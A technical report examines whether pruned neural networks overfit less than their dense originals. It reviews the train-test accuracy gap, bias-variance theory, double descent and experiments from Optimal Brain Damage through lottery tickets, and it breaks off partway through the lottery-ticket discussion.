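# Do pruned neural networks generalise better than their dense originals? The gap between training and test accuracy as evidence of overfitting

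## Pruning, overfitting and the gap between training and test accuracy

Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there, usually with more training afterwards. The weights are the numbers the network uses to compute its output. Training adjusts them over many passes through a set of labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. The original network, with every weight in place, is called the dense network.

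People prune neural networks mainly because smaller networks need less memory and energy. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. But since 1989 advocates of pruning have also claimed that a pruned network overfits less than its dense original and so does better on new data. They have often cited a narrower gap between training and test accuracy as proof.

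### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap

Training accuracy is the percentage of training examples that a network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same percentage on examples held back from training. The examples in both sets should be drawn independently at random from the same source. The section *Generalization* in Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, explains that without this or a similar assumption, there is no reason to expect a pattern found in one set to hold in the other.

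The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. Theorists usually define it as test error minus training error, which gives the same number.

Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new data because the weights were final before testing. It still has sampling error, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point for an accuracy near 93% on 10,000 test images. Training accuracy tends to overestimate accuracy on new data because the training procedure chose the weights for their success on the same examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states that the gap between accuracy on a sample and accuracy on new data averages zero if the weights were fixed in advance, but may not if they were chosen using the sample.

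Much of the confusion about pruning comes from two different uses of the word "overfitting". In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a section of Dive into Deep Learning, a model overfits when the gap between its training and test accuracy is large. The rest of this report uses a stricter sense, in which a network overfits when fitting peculiarities of its training sample lowers its accuracy on new data. A network can have a large gap and still be very accurate on new data. According to the same textbook, the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data.

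### How pruning works

Most pruning is iterative. The engineer trains the dense network, ranks its weights by some measure of importance, removes the lowest-ranked ones and retrains the rest. The engineer then repeats the ranking, removal and retraining until few enough weights remain.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) defines sparsity as the number of weights removed divided by the number in the dense network. A sparsity of 90% leaves 10% of the weights. Software removes weights by multiplying them all by a mask, a list with a zero for each removed weight and a one for each of the others. The mask keeps the removed weights at zero through all later training.

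Magnitude pruning, which uses the simplest measure of a weight's importance, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the reasoning that a weight near zero contributes little to the output. Han and colleagues set the cut-off for each layer at a chosen constant times the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

Pruned networks depend heavily on retraining to keep their accuracy. In Han and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections remained if the network was not retrained, but held until about a tenth remained if it was. They retrained from the surviving weights rather than new random ones, and lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a hundredth of its original value. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

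One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights in a single step. Iterative pruning removes them over several rounds, taking either the same number of weights each time or a fixed fraction of those still present. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) found one-shot pruning more effective at low sparsities and iterative pruning more effective at high ones. The fixed-fraction scheme also explains some oddly exact figures in the literature. For example, eight rounds that each remove 20% of the remaining weights leave 0.8⁸, or 16.78%, of the original weights, which is a sparsity of 83.22%.

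That figure appears in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022). In their version of the loop, they remove small weights, reset the learning rate to its value early in training, and repeat the rest of the schedule. After eight rounds, a pruned network has had nearly nine times as much training as a dense network trained once in the standard way. Comparing their accuracies alone therefore cannot separate the effect of smaller size from the effect of extra training.

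Pruning methods also differ in what they remove. The methods above delete single weights anywhere in the network. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) removes whole filters instead. A filter is a small block of weights that a layer of an image classifier applies at every position of its input to produce one feature map, a grid of responses. Removing a filter also removes its feature map and the weights in the next layer that took that map as input. Suppose a layer receives 64 maps, its filters measure 3 by 3, and the next layer has 128 filters of the same size. Deleting one filter then removes 64 × 9 = 576 weights from its own layer and 128 × 9 = 1,152 from the next.

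Filter pruning leaves a narrower dense network, which runs faster on ordinary hardware. Pruning individual weights sets many of them to zero but leaves the layers as wide as before, so a speed-up requires special software or chips. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, reports that pruning individual weights generally preserves more accuracy for the same number of weights removed. The distinction also matters for generalisation, because most research on how size affects it varies the width of networks, which filter pruning changes directly. A network with 90% of its individual weights removed is not obviously comparable to any narrow dense network.

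### Bias, variance and the classical case for fewer weights

The argument that fewer weights mean less overfitting comes from statistics. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set it out for neural networks. Suppose that the quantity to predict is *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*, where *f* is the true relationship and *ε* is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A network trained on a sample *S* predicts *f̂*(*x*; *S*). Averaged over all the samples *S* that might have come from the same source, and over the noise in *y*, its squared error at *x* is

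$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x;S))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_S\hat f(x;S)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat f(x;S)-\mathbb{E}_S\hat f(x;S))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.
$$

The bias-variance decomposition is derived by splitting the error into three parts: the noise, the difference between the truth and the average prediction, and the difference between the average prediction and the actual prediction. Squaring the sum gives three squares and some cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero.

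Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different samples. It comes from a model that is too limited or badly matched to the problem. Variance is how far the prediction moves when the training sample changes. Noise is the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of *f*. For example, suppose the true value is 5 and three equally likely training samples produce the predictions 2, 4 and 6. The average prediction is 4, so the squared bias is 1, and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The two add up to 3.67, which is also the average squared distance of the three predictions from 5.

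Geman and colleagues described the two extremes. A rule that ignores the data has no variance but most likely a large bias. A curve drawn through every data point has no bias at those points but reproduces their noise. They placed neural networks on this scale by size. A network with one hidden unit (an intermediate computing element) can represent few functions and is likely to be biased. A network with many hidden units and weights can pass through all the data, which lowers bias but risks high variance.

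In the classical view, a network with more weights can represent more functions, including functions that fit chance patterns in one sample. A network trained on that sample will tend to learn one of these functions. Its predictions then depend heavily on which sample it got (high variance), and its training accuracy is well above its accuracy on new data (a wide gap). Dive into Deep Learning lists the classical remedies as using fewer input features, fewer nonzero weights or smaller weights. Pruning is almost by definition the second of these.

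Han and colleagues wrote that as the weights become sparse the classifier has "much less prediction variance, which reduces over-fitting", and they attributed two small gains in accuracy to pruning having found the right capacity for the network. Jin and colleagues use the term "size-reduction hypothesis" for the general claim that pruning improves generalisation because the network has fewer weights. They trace it to Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s.

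Several steps in this argument are weak. The bias-variance decomposition holds for squared error, but classifiers are judged on right and wrong answers. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, note that classification error has no such clean decomposition, although they show that it cannot exceed four times the squared error. The number of weights also does not determine how many functions a model can fit. *Dive into Deep Learning* cites kernel methods, which in effect have infinitely many parameters but control their complexity by other means. Finally, variance does not always rise with model size. Neal and colleagues found that it fell as networks grew wider, while Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that it rose and then fell.

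The last link, from variance to the gap, needs the most care because variance is an average over many possible training samples, while a gap comes from one network trained on one sample. To estimate variance, a researcher has to train on several different samples and compare the predictions. Pruning papers commonly repeat an experiment with new random starting weights, but this is not enough because the training sample stays the same. For this reason, Neal and colleagues split the total variance into a part due to the draw of the data and a part due to the randomness of the training procedure.

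An exact result connects the gap to sensitivity, but it too concerns averages. It compares two networks, one trained on a sample and the other on the same sample with one example swapped for a fresh one. The first network will usually have the higher loss (error score) on the fresh example, because only the second trained on it. Zhao proves that this difference in loss, averaged over samples and over the position of the swapped example, equals the expected gap. A procedure therefore has a large average gap when training on an example changes the loss on that example a lot. This sensitivity is related to variance but is not the same quantity. The proof also gives no guarantee about the gap of any single trained network, and pruning experiments report only one network or a handful.

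### Higher test accuracy or a smaller gap

When researchers write that a pruned network "generalises better", some mean that its test accuracy is higher and others that its gap is smaller. Subtracting the dense network's gap from the pruned network's gives the relation between the two:

change in gap = change in training accuracy − change in test accuracy.

The gap narrows if test accuracy rises while training accuracy stays the same, but also if both fall and training accuracy falls further. The following figures are invented, but a pruning experiment could easily produce any of them.

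| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 93 | 7 | | | |
| Pruned A | 100 | 94 | 6 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Pruned B | 97 | 93 | 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Pruned C | 94 | 91 | 3 | −6 | −2 | −4 |

All three pruned networks have a narrower gap than the dense one, but only A has higher test accuracy. B has the same test accuracy as the dense network, and its gap is narrower only because its training accuracy is lower. C has the smallest gap of the four but the lowest test accuracy, so choosing the network with the smallest gap would mean choosing the one that performs worst on new images.

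B overfits less than the dense network in the sense that its gap is smaller, but not in the stricter sense. Its training accuracy is three points lower, yet its test accuracy is not measurably different, so the dense network's closer fit to its training data did no measurable harm. Textbooks treat a small gap together with poor training accuracy as a sign of the opposite problem. Dive into Deep Learning calls it underfitting and suggests a more complex model.

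A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still be useless. For example, a ten-class image classifier pruned to 100% sparsity gives the same answer for every image. If the classes are equally common, it scores about 10% on both the training and test sets, so its gap is close to zero. Its variance is also close to zero.

The gap can also widen when a network improves, because pruning and retraining can raise training accuracy more than test accuracy. Comparing gaps is reliable only between networks with the same training accuracy, and then it adds no information beyond test accuracy. If both networks reach 100% training accuracy, for example, the gap equals the test error. A's extra point is a real improvement, but removing weights may not have caused it, since pruned networks usually receive a lot of additional training.

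### Why removing weights should hurt

Until about 2018, the standard view was that test error followed a U-shaped curve as model size increased, with small models underfitting, large ones overfitting, and the best size in between. It followed, according to one statistics textbook, that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote this line in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and then show how test error changes as models grow beyond the size at which training error reaches zero.

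Belkin and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing size on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. Test error fell and then rose, as the U-shaped curve would predict, and peaked at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit its whole training set. In this experiment the threshold was about 40,000 weights (one for every combination of example and class), or roughly 50 hidden units. Past it, every network could fit the training set perfectly, and test error fell again. They named this pattern double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the pattern already appears in physicists' work from some three decades earlier, and that it occurs even in linear models.

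Linear regression makes the cause visible. Zhao gives the error for a model with *p* weights and *n* training examples when both are large, the inputs are independent random numbers, and the fitting rule selects the solution with the smallest weights whenever many fit equally well. With γ = *p*/*n*, noise variance σ² and true signal strength *r*², the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$
\frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \ (\gamma<1),\qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \ (\gamma>1).
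$$

With σ² and *r*² both set to 1, the error is 1 when there are half as many weights as examples (γ = 0.5), 9 at γ = 0.9, about 10.1 at γ = 1.1 and 1.5 at γ = 2. Near γ = 1, essentially one solution fits the data, and matching every noisy label distorts it. With many more weights than examples, many solutions fit, and the fitting rule can select a less distorted one. In this example, the error in the second descent never falls below 1, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. Double descent therefore does not mean that larger is always better, though Zhao cautions that real networks, which learn their own features, can do things this model cannot.

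Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran the key experiments on modern image classifiers in *Deep Double Descent*. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, and trained each version for a very long time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In some runs they added label noise. Each training example then had a fixed probability of receiving a random wrong label, assigned once before training. On CIFAR-10, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold when the labels were clean and peaked there when they were noisy. On CIFAR-100 it peaked even with clean labels. Beyond the threshold, test error fell as the networks got wider.

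The threshold depends on how long a network is trained as well as how many weights it has. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and longer training increases it. In the pruning loop, removing weights lowers effective complexity, but retraining may raise it. *Deep Double Descent* leaves the mechanism in deep networks as an open question, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still finds no complete theory. The peak's practical importance is also uncertain, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that one should no longer expect it under early stopping, the common practice of ending training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

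The second descent makes the effect of pruning puzzling. Most networks that engineers prune are large enough to fit their training sets perfectly or nearly so, which puts them past the threshold, where test error falls as networks grow. Removing weights should therefore move them back towards the peak and raise their test error. Yet Jin and colleagues report that pruning to a range of sparsities lowers test error, and they conclude that the size-reduction hypothesis is inconsistent with the effects of pruning.

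A pruned network could have higher test accuracy than its dense original for several reasons. The extra training could account for the improvement, with the removal of weights contributing little. Which weights are removed could also matter, so that a wide network with most of its weights removed behaves quite differently from a narrow dense one. Or reducing the network's size may itself help under particular conditions, most plausibly when some labels are wrong and not fitting them improves generalisation; pruning can even produce double descent as sparsity rises. Comparing the test accuracies of a dense network and its pruned version cannot distinguish between these explanations without controls, such as a dense network retrained on the same schedule, or a second network with the same number of weights removed at random.

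## The first pruning experiments and the claim that smaller networks overfit less

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla listed better generalisation first among the improvements they expected from removing unimportant weights. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on networks that read handwritten digits. They took it as known, from theory and experience, that a network with too many weights for its training data does badly on new data. They measured complexity by the number of nonzero weights, a measure they called "time-honored (albeit inexact)". Their experiments and later ones showed that networks can lose most of their weights and still work, but the evidence that the smaller networks overfit less is much weaker.

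### Optimal Brain Damage

The method removes the weights with the lowest saliency, which is the rise in training error that deleting a weight would cause. To measure saliency exactly, one would have to delete each weight in turn and run the whole training set through the network again. Le Cun and colleagues estimated it instead. Write *E* for the training error, *u*ᵢ for the weights and δ*u*ᵢ for a small change in each. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the change in error:

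$$
\delta E=\sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j+\text{higher-order terms}.
$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight *i*, *h*ᵢᵢ is its curvature, and *h*ᵢⱼ describes how weights *i* and *j* interact. Three approximations leave only the curvature terms:

- Training has reached a minimum of the error, where every slope is zero, so the first sum vanishes.
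- Deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction terms drop out.
- The error is nearly quadratic close to the minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Deleting weight *k* changes it by −*u*ₖ, and its saliency is therefore

$$
s_k=\tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2 .
$$

The approximation ignores interactions between weights to save computation. A network with 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million second derivatives, but computing only each weight's own second derivative takes about as much work as computing the gradient, which training does anyway.

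Saliency can rank weights differently from magnitude. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 100, and another is 1 with a curvature of 0.2. Their saliencies are 0.5 and 0.1, so Optimal Brain Damage deletes the larger weight, while magnitude pruning would delete the smaller one.

The formula measures a weight's effect on training error, not on error for new data. Deleting a weight that helps the network fit a mislabelled digit raises the training error, so that weight counts as important, just as a weight that detects a real feature of digits does. Any benefit for generalisation has to come indirectly, from the network having fewer weights.

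Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read digits from US zip codes. It had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared a weight. *Optimal Brain Damage* reports about 9,300 training and 3,350 test examples. The companion paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, gives 9,840 and 2,707, drawn from 9,298 handwritten and 3,349 printed digits. The first paper's figures may therefore be the counts of handwritten and printed digits.

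Deleting weights by saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The formula predicted the rise well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, after which the terms it neglects began to matter. With retraining, training and test error both stayed almost the same until about 1,500 weights, or 60%, had been deleted.

This is good evidence that the network had more weights than it needed, but not that the extra weights caused overfitting. If they had, removing them should have lowered the test error. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reported mistakes on 1.1% of training digits and 3.4% of test digits, so there was a gap that pruning could have narrowed.

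### A narrower gap from a worse fit

Le Cun and colleagues also used saliency to redesign an older digit network with about 10,000 weights. Charts of the saliencies showed that large groups of weights were expendable, so they removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. The researchers did not report how many fewer.

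The cut multiplied the training error by 10 and the test error by 1.5, so the ratio of test to training error fell by a factor of about 6.7. The AI researcher Karpathy, who reproduced the older network in 2022, quotes its original squared errors as 0.0025 in training and 0.018 in testing. If the cut started from those values, it left errors of about 0.025 and 0.027. The difference between them fell from 0.0155 to 0.002, so by that measure the network had almost stopped overfitting. But its squared error on new digits was 50% higher than before, and the gap narrowed only because the training error rose even more.

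The fall in test mistakes is a better argument for the smaller network. Squared error and the number of mistakes can move in opposite directions because a digit counts as correct whenever the right output is the highest, however far the outputs are from their targets. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that squared error was not the best objective for this task. But removing a layer changes both the depth of a network and its number of weights, and either change could have affected the number of mistakes.

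Optimal Brain Damage reported that accuracy improved slightly over a redesign that cut the network's weights by a factor of four by hand and then by more than two automatically. The published figures for the network after the manual cut, when it had 2,578 weights, show how small the gain may have been. The older network misclassified 0.14% of its training digits and 5.0% of its test digits, while the newer one misclassified 1.1% and 3.4%. The gap between training and test error therefore roughly halved, from about 4.9 points to 2.3. But the newer test set included 700 printed digits, which the network classified without error. Its roughly 92 mistakes were all among the 2,007 handwritten digits, a rate of 4.6%. The older network's test set also had 2,007 digits, so the comparable improvement is about 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The newer network had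 also trained on 2,549 additional printed digits.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1992 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the interaction terms. They found these terms to be large in every problem they examined, and argued that Optimal Brain Damage often deleted the wrong weights because it ignored them. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts all the surviving weights each time it deletes one. It looks for the change δ*w* to the whole list of weights that sets weight *k* to zero and raises the training error least. With *H* for the matrix of second derivatives, the change in weights and the resulting saliency *L*ₖ are

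$$
\delta w=-\frac{w_k}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\,H^{-1}e_k,\qquad L_k=\frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}},
$$

where *e*ₖ is a list with a one in position *k* and zeros elsewhere. If the weights do not interact, [*H*⁻¹]ₖₖ equals 1/*h*ₖₖ and the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

The adjustment matters most when two weights have overlapping effects. If the weights are 1 and 0.8, each with a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9 between them, deleting the second without adjusting the first raises the error by 0.32. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the first weight to 1.72 to compensate, which limits the increase in error to 0.06.

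Hassibi and Stork claimed that their method could remove more weights at the same training error and "thus" generalised better. Most of their results concern only the number of weights. On the MONK's problems, three small classification benchmarks, they removed 76%, 62% and 90% of the weights without changing training or test accuracy. Two of the dense networks already scored 100% on both sets, so pruning could not improve them. The third scored 93.4% in training and 97.2% in testing, a gap of −3.8 points, and kept those scores after pruning cut its weights from 39 to 4.

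Their evidence for better generalisation came from NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. Pruning cut its weights from 5,546 to 1,560, and test error fell about 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. However, they retrained the network partway through and then pruned it further. No dense network received the same extra training, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from removing weights.

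### The 1993 comparison

A year later, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues extended the earlier paper in *Optimal Brain Surgeon* and compared the two methods. They generated an artificial problem with two overlapping classes and five input variables, and drew 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The network had 64 weights and could not come close to fitting the training set perfectly. They retrained it for 60 passes through the data after each deletion by Optimal Brain Damage, but did not retrain it after deletions by Optimal Brain Surgeon.

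With Optimal Brain Surgeon, test error fell steadily until 22 weights had been removed, while training error generally rose. We would expect this pattern if pruning reduced overfitting in the strict sense, because the network fitted its training sample less closely and did better on new examples. With Optimal Brain Damage, test error fluctuated and rose on average.

Hassibi and colleagues blamed the retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon treats the network's remaining training errors as zero when it computes second derivatives, so its adjustments tend to preserve the network's outputs. Retraining pulls the outputs back towards the training labels, including any noise in them. This explanation is plausible, but the two procedures also removed different weights and adjusted the remaining ones differently, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

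The researchers also trained the network only until its test error reached a minimum, and then pruned it. Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered the test error further, and the error reached its lowest point after 17 deletions. Optimal Brain Damage produced no consistent improvement. The researchers took these results to mean that networks still overfit even when training stops at the lowest test error.

Hassibi and colleagues wrote that they treated test error as validation error, the score by which an engineer chooses among versions of a network. They used it to decide when to stop training, and its minimum marked the best number of deletions. The lowest point on a noisy curve tends to be partly luck, so a third set of examples, used for neither training nor selection, would probably have shown a smaller gain. The long, steady fall before the minimum is harder to explain by selection, although every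 point on that curve comes from the same 1,000 test examples.

Their second task used real data from a photocopier. A network with 65 weights predicted a control voltage with a typical error of 0.0124. After Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced it to 34 weights, the error was 0.012, an improvement so small that rounding could account for it. Optimal Brain Damage with retraining also left 34 weights, but the error was 0.023, nearly twice as large. The number of weights therefore cannot by itself determine how well a pruned network generalises.

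### Pruning against early stopping

Textbooks taught a preference for small networks. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, gave the rule of thumb that the smallest system able to fit the data generalises well. Prechelt (1996), in *Connection Pruning with Static and Adaptive Pruning Schedules*, had already observed that many pruning papers showed that networks could be made smaller without loss of generalisation, but not that they improved on a reasonably trained network of fixed size. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon both require training to the minimum of the training error before pruning. According to Prechelt, this often causes severe overfitting that pruning cannot repair. Such overfitting also makes the dense network easy to outperform.

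Prechelt compared two pruning methods with a stronger baseline, a dense network with early stopping, on 14 practical problems. He randomly divided each problem's data into training, validation and test sets three times, and ran each method 30 times on every division with each of two network designs, for a total of more than 7,500 runs. He did not use the test data to choose a network, which avoids the weakness of the 1993 study. Pruning was often significantly better than early stopping and rarely significantly worse.

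These are the most careful results of the decade in favour of pruning, but the pruned networks had an advantage besides their size. Each pruning run began with early stopping, then continued with pruning from the best network found so far. It typically took three to five times as many passes through the data as early stopping alone. The procedure then kept the network with the lowest validation error from the entire run, so a pruning run could never finish with a higher validation error than its own early-stopped network, and it had many more chances to find a lower one. Prechelt did not give the dense networks the extra passes or the extra networks to choose from.

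Other researchers doubted the premise that large networks overfit. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles quoted a 1991 report by Martin and Pittman, who found "only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization". Caruana and his colleagues then trained networks with about 500 to 100,000 weights on seven problems, with only 100 to 1,000 training examples each. With early stopping, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the differences were so small that it took many trials to confirm them statistically. A network slightly too small usually generalised worse than one far too large.

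Caruana and colleagues also compared the predictions of a network with 800 hidden units, at successive points in training, with those of the best smaller networks. The large network's predictions were first closest to those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then 25, then 50. Stopping training early could therefore make a large network behave much like a small one without removing any weights. If so, much of the overfitting that pruning was meant to reduce came from training for too long.

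### Han and colleagues and the right capacity

Pruning became prominent again in 2015, when Han and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to networks thousands of times larger than those in the early studies. The table gives the networks' error rates on held-out images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among its first five choices.

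| Network and measure | Weights before | Weights after | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, digits | 267,000 | 22,000 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 431,000 | 36,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, photographs, top-1 | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78 | 42.77 |
| AlexNet, photographs, top-5 | 61 million | 6.7 million | 19.73 | 19.67 |
| VGG-16, photographs, top-1 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50 | 31.34 |
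| VGG-16, photographs, top-5 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 11.32 | 10.88 |

Every error rate fell, but most of the changes were tiny. LeNet-300-100's error fell by 0.05 percentage points, or five images out of 10,000. AlexNet's top-1 error also fell by five images, but out of 50,000. Only the top-5 improvement for VGG-16, about 220 images, is clearly larger than the standard error of the measurement.

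Han and colleagues attribute two gains in accuracy to the network having the right capacity. Both gains appear among the AlexNet versions on their curve of accuracy against size, not in the table. The researchers reported no training accuracy for any network, so their results include neither the gap between training and test accuracy nor any other direct measure of overfitting. Better accuracy would be consistent with their explanation, but also with better training.

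Retraining the pruned AlexNet took more than twice as long as the original training. It continued until accuracy levelled off, according to the authors' reply to reviewers in NeurIPS's reviews of *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Network*. The dense network in the comparison came from a public library of trained models and did not receive this extra training.

Han and colleagues also lowered the dropout rate during retraining. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off random units at each training step. They multiplied the rate by the square root of the fraction of connections left, reasoning that pruning had already reduced the network's capacity. In a layer that kept 9% of its connections, a rate of 0.5 would fall to 0.15. The pruned network therefore differed from the dense one in its dropout rate as well as its size and length of training.

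### Whether the number of weights was the cause

None of these studies isolated the effect of the number of weights, and none kept training the dense network for as long as the pruned one, a control that later researchers added. Le Cun and colleagues did test deleting weights at random, and the results were too bad to fit on the same chart. But they reported only the effect on training error before any retraining, which can't show whether the network overfit less.

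One of Han and colleagues' comparisons counts against their explanation. Besides pruning AlexNet, they reported a version with smaller layers, which they called the "naive cut". It had 13.8 million weights, about twice as many as the pruned network, yet its top-1 error was 47.18%, compared with 42.77% for the pruned network. If the pruned network did well because 6.7 million weights was close to the right capacity, a network with 13.8 million should not have had an error more than four points higher than the original with 61 million. The difference must lie in which connections remained or in how the networks reached their final weights.

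## Lottery tickets: higher test accuracy with training accuracy at 100%

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned networks by magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and retrained the networks. Many of these pruned networks reached higher test accuracy than their dense originals, even though both fitted the training set perfectly. Frankle and Carbin concluded that the pruned networks generalised better, and suggested that the dense ones may have overfitted. But their control experiment shows that fewer weights alone do not produce the gain, and later researchers found that most of the gain disappears when the dense network is well trained.

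### Training again from the original starting weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give a dense network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of iterations. Each iteration adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, usually the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in step 1.
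5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain, then train the network one last time.

Frankle and Carbin hypothesised that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that can match the dense network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights, in at most as many iterations. They called such a network a winning ticket because its weights happened to start at values that suit training. They also found winning tickets with higher test accuracy than the dense network, which the hypothesis does not require.

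In the earlier studies, extra training of the surviving weights could explain a gain. Frankle and Carbin rule this out by resetting those weights and then training them for no longer than the dense network. However, extra training did influence which weights survived. To find a ticket with 13.5% of the network's weights, they trained the network about nine times on the same examples and used each result to choose which weights to remove next.

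### Gains on digits and photographs

Frankle and Carbin first experimented on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with LeNet-300-100, a small network that Han and colleagues had also pruned. They also used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, with three networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, named after their number of convolutional layers (layers made of filters). They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

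They set aside 5,000 training images as a validation set and defined early stopping as the iteration with the lowest validation loss. They always continued training to the end, so they could compare the same networks at both points. The table gives the largest gains over the dense network at early stopping.

| Network | Images | Weights in dense network | Largest gain in test accuracy (points) | Weights left at that gain (%) |
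|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 266,000 | just over 0.3 | 13.5 |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 3.3 | 26.4 |

Each gain is measured at the highest point on a curve of test accuracy against sparsity, so it is slightly overstated. But this could hardly explain gains of more than three points, and all three convolutional networks stayed above the dense average until only about 2% of their weights remained. The pruned networks also learned faster, with Conv-2 and Conv-4 reaching early stopping up to 3.5 times sooner than their dense originals.

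Pruning still improved accuracy when the networks were trained with dropout. Dropout raised the accuracy of the three dense convolutional networks by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added up to 2.3 points for Conv-2, 4.6 for Conv-4 and 4.7 for Conv-6.

### Better optimisation or better generalisation

Frankle and Carbin drew different conclusions from the same networks at two points in training. At early stopping, training accuracy rose with pruning much as test accuracy did. They wrote that this seemed to imply that winning tickets "optimize more effectively but do not generalize better". By the last iteration, nearly all the networks had reached 100% training accuracy, and the winning tickets still had higher test accuracy. They interpreted this smaller gap between training and test accuracy as better generalisation.

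For LeNet-300-100, however, the gain in test accuracy was almost the same at early stopping (just over 0.3 points) as at the end of training (up to 0.35 points, or 35 of the 10,000 test images). At early stopping, the ticket also had higher training accuracy than the dense network, but by the end both had reached 100%. The ticket's advantage in reading new digits was about equal in both cases, so it makes little sense to credit it with better generalisation only at the end.

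When both networks have 100% training accuracy, a ticket that gains 0.35 points of test accuracy must also narrow the gap by 0.35 points, so the smaller gap at the end of training is not a second piece of evidence.

The winning tickets fitted their training sets more closely than the dense networks did at early stopping, and equally closely at the end. They therefore also did not show the classical pattern that Hassibi and colleagues saw in 1993, in which training error rose as test error fell. Pruning may still have changed which of the many possible perfect fits the network reached, but we cannot tell that from training accuracy.

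### The same connections with new starting weights

As pruning continued, test accuracy rose and then fell. Frankle and Carbin called this curve an "Occam's Hill", in which the dense network is too complex, "perhaps overfitting", and the most heavily pruned networks are too simple. This is a form of the size-reduction hypothesis, and their random-restart control is evidence against it. They kept each ticket's connections, gave the surviving weights new random starting values and retrained the network. They did this three times per ticket, for a total of 15 restarted networks at every sparsity.

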